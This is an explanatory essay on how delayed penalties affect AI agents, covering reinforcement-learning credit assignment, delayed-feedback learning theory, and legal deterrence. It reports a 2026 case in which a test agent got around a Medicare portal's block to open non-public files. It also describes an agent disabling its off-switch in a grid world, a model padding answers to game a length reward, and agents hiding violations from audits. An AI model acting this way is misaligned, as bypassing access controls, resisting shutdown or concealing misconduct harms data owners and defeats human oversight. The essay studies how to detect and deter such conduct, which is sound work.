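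An accurate critic can make a low λ harmless. Suppose the score is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and the critic's prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the agent deletes the file. That drop of 0.7 counts against the deletion immediately, 460 steps before the tests. The critic's prediction bridges the delay, like the light in the rat experiment. Unlike dread, it adds nothing to the total penalty, because with γ at 1 the prediction errors over an episode always add up to the actual score minus the critic's first prediction.

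When the critic is inaccurate and λ is low, early actions get their credit mostly from the critic's errors. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on other problems then declined markedly. A λ of 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The best compromise in that study was to raise λ with the length of the answer, so that the final surprise kept about 8% of its weight at the first word regardless of length. *TPPO* (2026), another recent variant of PPO, sets both γ and λ to 1 in its main experiments.

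### One score for a whole episode

Some methods don't use a critic and simply give every step of an episode the same credit. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts a task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose six of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0. The average is 0.75, so every step in a passing attempt gets +0.25 and every step in a failing one gets −0.75. (GRPO usually rescales these numbers, which doesn't affect the argument.)

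If the agent deleted the file only in the two failing attempts, the deletion gets −1.5 in total. Reading the instructions, which it did in all eight attempts, gets 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 0, so the penalty for a step that didn't cause the failures cancels out. But if the agent wrote a useful test in only one attempt, and that attempt failed for another reason, the test gets −0.75. Correcting this takes more attempts, including some in which the agent writes the same test and passes. If all eight attempts fail, every step gets zero and the model learns nothing from them.

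Longer tasks leave more room for such accidents. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, feedback on the final outcome grows sparser and noisier per step as the task gets longer. It also notes that researchers have returned to eligibility traces, but now apply them selectively, because giving every step equal credit dilutes the signal where it is most informative.

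### Attaching a late penalty to the logged action

A rat in a conditioning experiment must rely on its own memory to connect a shock with a lever press. An AI agent's trainer can keep a complete record of what the agent saw and did, and can attach a penalty to the exact action months later. If an auditor finds that the agent deleted a file at step 40, the trainer can enter −1 at step 40 instead of at a later step, such as 500. This fully restores the link between the action and the penalty, and discounting over the intervening steps doesn't weaken the penalty.

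*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment on where to apply such a penalty. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward that depended partly on the length of its answers. The model began padding its answers with repetition, so they added a small penalty for repeated passages. They gave the penalty and the reward for correct answers separate discount factors, and tried 1, 0.999 and 0.99 in different combinations.

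The penalty worked best with a low discount factor, which concentrated it on the repeated words, and less well as a single deduction for the whole answer. With a factor of 1, a penalty at the 10,000th word-piece of an answer reaches all the earlier ones in full, but at 0.99 it loses half its weight within 69 word-pieces. The reward for a correct answer needed a high factor. When the researchers lowered it, the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't lead straight to a solution, and its results got worse. Discounting weakens a threat to a human offender, but discounting the penalty improved the training here because it kept the penalty near a fault whose position the researchers already knew.

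A log can't help with a penalty that comes after the episode has ended. If a coding agent leaves a security hole and someone exploits it a month later, the training algorithm has already added up the rewards without that penalty, so the hole doesn't lower the agent's total reward at any discount factor. The trainer could wait before using the log, or go back to it when the damage is discovered, but the policy will usually have changed by then.

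PPO handles small changes in the policy by comparing how likely the action is now with how likely it was when the agent took it. Suppose the chance of deleting the file has fallen from 20% to 2%, a ratio of 0.1. With the usual settings, a penalty has no further effect once the ratio is below 0.8, which is reasonable because the policy has already moved in the right direction. If the chance has instead risen from 2% to 10%, the ratio is 5 and the penalty has five times its usual effect, so a few old records can dominate the training. The problem is worse for whole sequences because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take each of 100 actions, the ratio for the whole sequence is about 131.

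### The cost of acting before the feedback comes

A perfect record also can't undo what the agent did while it waited for feedback. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each takes a harmful shortcut once an hour. If the first report of the harm takes a day, the copies will have taken the shortcut about 24,000 times by then. The drivers in Říčany did the same kind of harm by speeding until their tickets came. A safety filter called a shield can limit this harm by blocking dangerous actions before they take effect. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to systems that observe their surroundings late.

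Mathematicians measure the harm from waiting as regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by always using the best single strategy. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, use the example of a website that has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it has data on whether earlier visitors clicked. Each late result has a time stamp, so the learner can match it to the choice that produced it.

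"Online Learning under Delayed Feedback" (Joulani et al., 2013) found that the effect of delay on regret depends on how the results arise. In a stochastic problem, where each option's results vary randomly around a fixed average, delay adds an amount to the regret that depends on how many results are outstanding at once. In an adversarial problem, where the results can change in any way, delay multiplies the regret.

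Their method for adversarial problems shows why delay multiplies regret. While one copy of the learner waits for a result, another makes the next choice. With a constant delay of 99 rounds, 100 copies take turns, and each sees only a hundredth of the results. Suppose there are ten options and a learner's regret is about the square root of the product of options and rounds. Without delay, the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 320. With the delay, each copy plays 100 rounds and has a regret of about 32, for a total of about 3,200. The copies repeat one another's early mistakes because they don't share what they learn.

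Later researchers found better methods for adversarial problems. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible method for choosing among a fixed set of options adds regret of only about the square root of the delays summed over all rounds. In the example, the delays sum to 990,000 rounds, so the regret is about 320 + 1,000, or 1,320 instead of 3,200, ignoring constant factors. The added regret still grows with the number of rounds, unlike in a stochastic problem.

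*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) extends the square-root result to problems with a continuous range of options, such as choosing a price. In the adversarial case, its algorithm must be given the total delay in advance to achieve the best guarantee, which would be hard when harms come to light at unpredictable times.

If the late results have no time stamp, the learner also has to solve the credit assignment problem. Liotet describes a 2018 method in which the learner keeps choosing the same option for a while, so that most of the results arriving in that period come from that option.

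### Step-by-step feedback for language-model agents

Language-model agents often take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether they have succeeded, and a critic, the model that predicts future reward during training, can be least reliable for the early steps. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this on simulated household tasks and an online shopping task. They stopped an agent partway through a task, had it try several different next actions, and continued from each one several times. They ranked the actions by their average results, then checked how often a PPO critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order. The critic was less accurate for decisions further from the end of the task, and its accuracy was close to chance for the most distant third.

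The test itself may cause some of that decline. An agent often has time to recover from an early mistake, so early actions may differ less in their final results. A handful of continuations may then not be enough to rank those actions correctly, and even a perfect critic would seem to do worse on early decisions.

In Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, the critic also predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task. An action gets extra credit if that probability rises afterward and loses credit if it falls. SCALE gives this adjustment less weight when the predictions have been poor. The researchers compared SCALE with GRPO and with GiGPO, which compares the actions the agent took when different attempts reached the same situation. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each method and averaged the results of three runs.

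| Tasks completed | Whole-episode credit (GRPO) | Credit from repeated situations (GiGPO) | Credit from predicted success (SCALE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| Simulated science experiments | 49.1% | 53.4% | 66.5% |
| Online shopping | 66.1% | 72.8% | 83.8% |

Two methods that give each step its own credit did better than GRPO on all three sets of tasks. But step-by-step credit isn't enough by itself, since ordinary PPO also uses it and completed only 24.0% of the science tasks, less than half as many as GRPO.

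When Liu and colleagues removed parts of SCALE, they found that poor step-by-step credit could be worse than none. On a test of using software tools, the full method scored 51.75 and a version without step-by-step credit scored 46.25. A version that based credit only on the immediate change in predicted success, and not on later changes, scored 39.75. A version with no success prediction still scored 43.25, against 36.25 for PPO, so some of SCALE's advantage over PPO may have another source. Developers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and all the models were small.

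Step-by-step credit can go wrong because what happens after an action also depends on later actions and on luck. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes a household task in which GiGPO, a method that assigns credit this way, gave its largest reward to a detour. The paper's method instead divides a task at points of real progress, such as picking up the right object, and compares how different attempts handled each part.

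Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, address the same problem by weighting step-by-step credit according to how much the action explains the results. If the choice of action accounts for one unit of the variation in the final score and later events account for four, the method keeps a fifth of the step's own credit and otherwise relies on the score for the whole episode. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of credit, but sets the mixture by how low a probability the model had assigned to its own response.

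Other researchers add information that the final score lacks. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses immediate responses from the agent's environment and a record of the agent's repeated failures. For the coding agent, an error message straight after the deletion could serve as an early penalty. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead revises the value of each step once the outcome is known. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes this method as one in which the language model itself reviews the attempt and judges its steps. This resembles a parent explaining a late punishment, except that the model may misjudge which step was at fault.

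### Penalties for predicted harm

A penalty for an irreversible mistake comes too late, even if it is assigned to the action that caused the mistake. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. The designers can correct the reward afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. Turner and colleagues therefore propose penalizing an action immediately for its predicted effects.

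Their method gives the agent a set of extra goals and estimates how well it could still pursue each one after an action, compared with doing nothing. It adds up the differences, scales the total, and subtracts this penalty from the ordinary reward. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to reach, so it brings a large penalty even if nobody thought to forbid it. The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without causing side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner. They usually gave the agent 30 randomly generated extra goals, but as few as five were enough to discourage side effects.

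Such a penalty can fall on harmless behaviour, depending on what the agent's action is compared with. If the comparison is with the starting state, the agent can lose reward because the hands of a clock have moved. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away to match that world. Turner and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But when they made the penalty too strong, the agent never finished its task, because finishing also ended its ability to pursue the extra goals.

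The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' method also failed to penalize a delayed effect. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. If the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is only the difference of 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on. The version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed this test. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps of doing nothing after each option, so that the comparison includes the shutdown and the penalty is much larger.

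When harm is rare, penalties based on even an accurate predictor will often fall on harmless actions. Suppose 1 in 100 actions is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it flags 9 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, so about 85% of the penalties are wrong. A trainer who waits for the actual outcome can correct some of these errors. In SCALE, for example, the real result always replaces the last prediction. If the predicted chance of success falls after a harmless step and the agent succeeds anyway, later steps get the credit back and the critic learns from the error. A penalty for predicted harm that never happens stays in place unless someone goes back to the log and removes it.

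## Penalties for AI agents whose misconduct is discovered late

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending as part of a test of an unreleased model. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

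The misconduct in this case was detected late. It would also have been unclear whom to penalize in September, since a fine has no effect on a model whose behavior doesn't depend on money.

### From breach to notice

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
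|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of the incident | 92 |

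OpenAI took 83 days to send its email, about as long as the slowest speeding tickets took in Říčany. In Říčany only the notice was late, but nobody knew about the Medicare breach for most of the delay. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It started the review after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

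The government's own systems had missed the breach, so detection depended on OpenAI, the company that would be blamed for it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. There has been no formal penalty so far. The news aggregator HeadTopics reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that observers did not expect OpenAI to face consequences.

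OpenAI did face the kind of informal consequences that Nagin describes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologized to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, less than four weeks after the email. The public embarrassment came soon after the government found out, but more than three months after the act.

### Whom a penalty can deter

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) doubts that the incentives lawyers and economists usually rely on will work on AI agents. These incentives appeal to a human agent's self-interest. A company shares profits with its managers so that they want what the shareholders want, and threatens penalties to discourage them from taking advantage of their position. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever their programmers tell them to.

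Programmers could make an agent care about its own money, but Kolt thinks this might make matters worse. An agent that wanted to keep its money would have a reason to favour itself over the person it worked for. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, writes that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense knows what he should be doing, but an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may be unable to handle an unfamiliar question, and no penalty would make it more competent.

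The Medicare agent doesn't fit easily into either category. It was competent enough to get around a block, and there is no sign that it wanted anything for itself. It was pursuing its assigned task by means that OpenAI says it did not intend. A penalty might influence such an agent if it affected the task. For example, an agent that seeks the highest possible test score gains nothing by bypassing a block if the test gives zero for any answer obtained that way. This is consistent with Lemley and Casey's remark, because the programmers choose what the agent maximizes. But only the developer can set up such a penalty, not a court that fines the agent.

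This is the main argument for penalizing the people behind the agent. A developer values money and can change the agent's training, restrict its tools or monitor it more closely. An operator, the person or firm that puts the agent to work, decides which accounts and files it can reach. OpenAI was both in the Medicare case. In the earlier example of an unauthorised payment to a supplier, one company trained the purchasing agent and another let it pay suppliers without approval. Suppose the payment cost 1,000, and the developer could have prevented it for 600, while the operator could have prevented it for 20 by requiring a signature. Making the operator pay for the loss would then encourage the cheaper precaution. If the flaw were in the training and affected every customer, it might be better to penalize the developer.

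The opposing argument is that a penalty punishes bad luck if the developer could not have predicted what its agent would do. Australia's review of the Medicare incident suggested a "failure to prevent" offence that takes this into account. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A company that had monitored its agents properly could then defend itself even if one of them did something unexpected.

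The government said in November 2026 that it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the one on criminal law was only to consider options. A bill is due in 2027.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, an 83-day delay would reduce the weight a company gives a fine by only about 2%, but the delay may matter more to individual employees. A manager who saved money by reducing monitoring could have collected a bonus and changed jobs before anyone discovered the misconduct, and his former employer would pay the fine.

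### Why a fine teaches the model nothing

A deployed language model's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and on the text it receives while working. Fining the developer changes neither. If the model behind the Medicare agent received the same task after a fine, it would be just as likely to look for a way around the block, unless someone had retrained it or told it something new.

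A fine can still affect the model indirectly by giving the company a reason to act, though OpenAI made changes even without being fined. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm went off if they used the internet in unauthorized ways. These precautions may stop an agent before it does harm, whatever it has learned. But the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed OpenAI, so it's hard to say how much the Australian case contributed to the changes.

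If the model is still in use, the company can also retrain it by penalizing the logged action. If the company has retired the model, it can train the successor on the same case. The successor then learns from a penalty for something it never did, which is closer to general than to specific deterrence.

Telling the agent about a penalty is quicker. An operator could write in the agent's instructions that any result it gets by bypassing a block will count as zero. This requires no training, but it works only while the instructions are in the agent's context, so an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones needs the warning every time.

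A model may respond to such a warning without weighing the penalty. "You will lose 10 points if you bypass a block" also shows that the operator doesn't want blocks bypassed, and a model trained to follow instructions may comply for that reason alone. Kolt acknowledges that language models might respond to some human incentives, and cites Max Woolf's 2024 analysis of whether ChatGPT writes better text when a user offers it a tip. A tip has the same ambiguity, because offering one also shows that the user wants a good answer.

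An experimenter could separate the effect of the penalty from that of the prohibition by giving a model the same prohibition each time and varying the penalty from none to 1 point to 100 points. If only the prohibition matters, the size of the penalty should make no difference. The experimenter could then keep the size the same and vary whether the model loses the points immediately, at the end of the task, or after an audit next month.

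A model that only adds up points should treat early and late penalties the same, provided that the late deduction still counts towards its total. A model that imitates human decisions in its training text might comply less often when the penalty is further away, as if it discounted later penalties, even though waiting does it no harm.

The experimenter would have to state the chance of detection in every version. Otherwise, a prompt that mentions an audit next month may suggest that nobody is watching now, and the model could respond to the lower chance of being caught instead of the delay. The experimenter should also check whether a model that seems to comply has started hiding its violations. Hiding them is a reasonable response to a penalty that depends on detection, and it would reduce the number of detected violations just as deterrence would.

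### Gains that accumulate until discovery

Discounting reduces the weight an agent gives to a delayed penalty. Late detection can also increase the gain from misconduct, because an undiscovered offender can keep offending. Researchers can separate the two effects by using a repeated game, in which the same parties interact many times.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent buys from a supplier once in every period. The purchasing side earns 3 in each period if it deals honestly and 5 if it cheats. When the supplier discovers the cheating, it stops giving favourable terms, and the purchasing side earns only 1 in every period after that. Let δ be the discount factor per period, and suppose that discovery takes k periods. Honest dealing is worth

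3/(1 − δ)

and cheating until discovery is worth

[5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k]/(1 − δ)

Honesty is worth at least as much to the agent as misconduct if δ^k is at least 0.5, where δ is the agent's discount factor and k is the number of periods before discovery. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period, and at least about 0.93 if it takes ten.

Part of this increase comes from ordinary discounting, since the loss of good terms comes later. To measure that part, suppose the purchasing side cheats only once and then deals honestly until the supplier finds out. It gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every period after discovery, so honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ^k is at least 1 − δ.

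| Periods until discovery | Discount factor needed to deter one act | Needed to deter cheating until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten periods until discovery, an agent that cheats once gains 2 and loses about 7, so cheating once isn't worthwhile. An agent that cheats in all ten periods loses the same 7 but gains about 13. The supplier's response is equally late and severe in both cases, but it deters only the single act.

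These factors are per period, so they are easy to meet if the periods are short. If a period is a day and a company has a discount factor of 0.95 a year, cheating is profitable only if discovery takes more than 13 years. A patient company that expects to deal with the same supplier indefinitely should therefore behave well even if discovery takes years.

That changes if the relationship may end. With a 10% chance in each period that it ends and leaves nothing further to gain or lose, even someone who doesn't discount at all has an effective discount factor of 0.9. A delay of ten periods then makes cheating worthwhile. AI agents are easy to replace, so if the supplier could punish only the individual agent, that agent might often be gone before the supplier found out. If the supplier instead holds the operator responsible for all its agents, replacing one doesn't end the relationship.

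A fixed fine has a similar weakness. Suppose a firm saves 10 a day by running an agent without a monitor that would have stopped its violations, and the fine is 200. If discovery is certain to come within 20 days, the firm gains nothing. If discovery takes 83 days, the time OpenAI took to notify Australia, the firm saves 830 and keeps 630 after paying the fine. A penalty equal to everything the firm had saved, plus a fixed amount, would grow with the delay. If the chance of discovery were one in two, the firm would need to repay at least twice its savings.

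### Making it worthwhile to look and to report

A regulator can shorten this period only if someone looks for violations. Kolt expects monitoring to be expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and difficult when they make business decisions whose quality is hard to judge. He also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something circular in having people check systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may make the same kinds of mistakes. Even when monitoring identifies misconduct, someone still has to act on it.

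The developer usually has the best records but may not want to search them. OpenAI put the cost of its log review at more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age, so a month of searching would cost over US$15 million. If the law fined a company heavily for each breach it found and reported, and ignored those it never discovered, the company would avoid both the fines and the cost of the search by not looking.

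OpenAI did look, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that it is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of the country's government websites. Both companies acknowledged that they had no legal duty to tell the government about such a breach. Concern for their reputations may have been enough reason to look, at least after the attack on Hugging Face had attracted so much attention.

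A company that finds a breach has to decide whether to report it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover an unreported breach, and that the penalty is then 1,000. Staying silent has an expected cost of 100, so a company that cares only about money will report the breach only if the penalty for a reported breach is below 100. This is the argument for leniency towards companies that report breaches. Under the Australian plans, companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics.

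Leniency also weakens the deterrent against the breach itself. If skipping a safeguard saves 200 and a reported breach costs less than 100, the company may skip the safeguard and report whatever goes wrong. To keep the penalty for a reported breach at 250, the legislator would have to raise the penalty for a concealed one above 2,500. Alternatively, if concealment were made easier to discover, with a 30% chance of discovery, a penalty of about 833 for concealment would be enough.

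The Australian government plans to make reporting mandatory. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome such a law. The review recommended a deadline, but its length was still unclear in November.

The effect of that deadline depends on when it starts. OpenAI needed at most 54 days to find the Medicare breach and then about 29 more to report it. A deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the reporting delay, and a company that never checks its logs would never trigger it. A deadline that runs from the breach would give companies a reason to check, but it would punish some that had looked carefully and still found the problem late. The government's plan for independent checks of AI models addresses slow discovery more directly, as does real-time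 monitoring. OpenAI told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, and Kwon credited the new alarm.

### Deposits held until someone can check

When misconduct is likely to be discovered late, a regulator or trading partner can require an operator to leave a deposit before its agent acts. The operator gets the deposit back after a fixed period unless someone discovers a violation by then. For example, if a purchasing agent claims that goods have arrived, the regulator or trading partner could hold the deposit until someone has counted them.

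If a violation brings a gain of G and surfaces within the holding period with probability s, the deposit B deters it when

s × B > G

For a gain of 200, the deposit must exceed 400 if half of violations are discovered before the holding period ends, and 250 if 80% are. A longer holding period therefore allows a smaller deposit but locks up the money for longer.

Suppose that half of all hidden violations surface in the first six months, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. Suppose also that the operator could otherwise have earned 10% a year on its money.

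| Holding period | Violations that surface in time | Deposit needed | Interest lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | 683 | 17 |
| 6 months | 50% | 400 | 20 |
| 14 months | 80% | 250 | 29 |
| 24 months | 94% | 213 | 43 |

The shortest holding period costs the least interest, because doubling the period cuts the required deposit by less than half. But it requires a deposit more than three times as large as the longest period does. A large company might choose three months, while a small one might have to accept two years because it can't raise the 683 needed for three months. Honest operators lose interest too. If a thousand of them each deposit 400 for six months, they lose 20,000 in total, however few violations they would have committed.

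An operator still discounts a penalty that is taken from a deposit. It gives up the money at the start whether or not its agent behaves, so a violation can cost it only the later refund. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the deposit for the six-month period would have to be about 420 instead of 400. Paying the operator interest at that rate would make the increase unnecessary and offset the cost of having the money locked up.

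The main advantage of a deposit is that the money is still there when the violation is discovered. Suppose an operator has assets of 300 and half of its violations are eventually discovered. Whether the fine is 1,000 or 10,000, the operator can lose only 300, or 150 on average, which isn't enough to deter a violation that gains it 200. It loses even less if it has spent its money or closed by the time of discovery. The same applies to an AI agent with its own small account, which the operator can empty before replacing the agent.

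A deposit makes better use of the operator's 300. In the example, two thirds of violations surface within about nine and a half months, so a deposit of 300 held slightly longer than that is enough to deter violations. No deposit can deter an operator with less than 200, because even if it were certain to lose all of that money, it would lose less than it gained. Its trading partners could instead limit the gain, for instance by capping its agent's payments at 100.

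One deposit also covers only one violation. An agent that could commit ten before the first was discovered would gain 2,000 and still risk only 400. The operator therefore needs a separate deposit for each unchecked action, or the agent has to stop after a set number of unchecked actions until someone reviews them. For high-speed agents, separate deposits would quickly tie up a lot of money, and a limit on unchecked actions would often force them to wait.

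### When it pays to wait

A late penalty can be more accurate than a prompt one. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had delayed its notice to Australia to establish the facts, but Kwon later concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He was talking about notice, and there is more reason to wait before imposing a penalty. A mistaken penalty harms someone who did nothing wrong, while a mistaken warning can be corrected the next day.

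In 1991, the economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce modeled partners who receive only noisy signals of each other's effort. They found that if the partners are patient, a longer delay in reporting the accumulated signals can help them cooperate. Several signals together are more reliable than one, and punishing after every bad signal would often punish honest partners.

Suppose a monthly check flags 50% of agents that cheated that month and 10% of those that didn't, and a month of cheating brings a gain of 10. If the operator pays a fine after every flag, cheating raises the chance of a fine by 40 percentage points, so a fine of 25 cancels the gain on average. But an operator whose agent never cheats will still get an average of 1.2 flags a year and pay 30 in fines.

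Suppose the regulator instead keeps the results secret and imposes one fine at the end of the year on anyone with at least four flags. An agent that cheated every month has about a 93% chance of reaching four, compared with 2.6% for an honest one. Cheating in a single month raises the chance from 2.6% to only 5.4%, so deterring it takes a much larger fine, about 352. Honest operators still lose only about 9 a year on average, compared with 30 under prompt fines.

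| Rule | Fine needed | Chance that an honest operator pays at least once a year | Its average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine after every flag | 25 | 72% | 30 |
| One fine for four or more flags in a year | 352 | 2.6% | 9 |

The flag count has to stay secret during the year. An operator that learned in August that its agent already had four flags could let the agent cheat for the rest of the year without any further penalty. One that learned at the end of September that its agent had none could do the same, since three more months can't produce four flags. The calculation also assumes that the flags are independent. If the check keeps flagging an honest agent because of the same harmless habit, collecting more flags doesn't make the result more accurate.

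Waiting also helps when players receive information at different times. In a 2014 paper, Drew Fudenberg, Yuhta Ishii and Scott Duke Kominers studied repeated games in which information about past actions arrives after random delays. If one player responds as soon as it sees evidence of cheating, another who hasn't yet seen that evidence may mistake the response for cheating and retaliate. The economists constructed strategies in which players wait until everyone has very probably received the information. They proved that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation.

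Two companies' purchasing agents could have the same problem. If one receives a fraud report on Monday and cancels its orders, the other, which doesn't see the report until Thursday, may treat the cancellation as a breach of contract. The agents could avoid this by agreeing to respond on Friday, provided the fraud can safely continue until then.

Both arguments for waiting are strongest when the offender is patient, will still exist at the end of the wait and can pay a larger penalty. A small operator with assets of 300 couldn't pay the yearly fine of 352, and one that expected to close in November would ignore it. Pooling evidence also doesn't help with a single irreversible act, because there may be no second signal.

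The danger can be addressed immediately even when a penalty should wait. An operator can suspend an agent after the first flag and decide weeks later whether anyone deserves a fine. Suspension also stops gains from the misconduct from accumulating, although it disrupts honest operators' work whenever the flag is wrong. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on 12 August with what it then knew, the agency could have begun repairing the portal about a month earlier, and the government would still have had time to establish the facts before considering a penalty.
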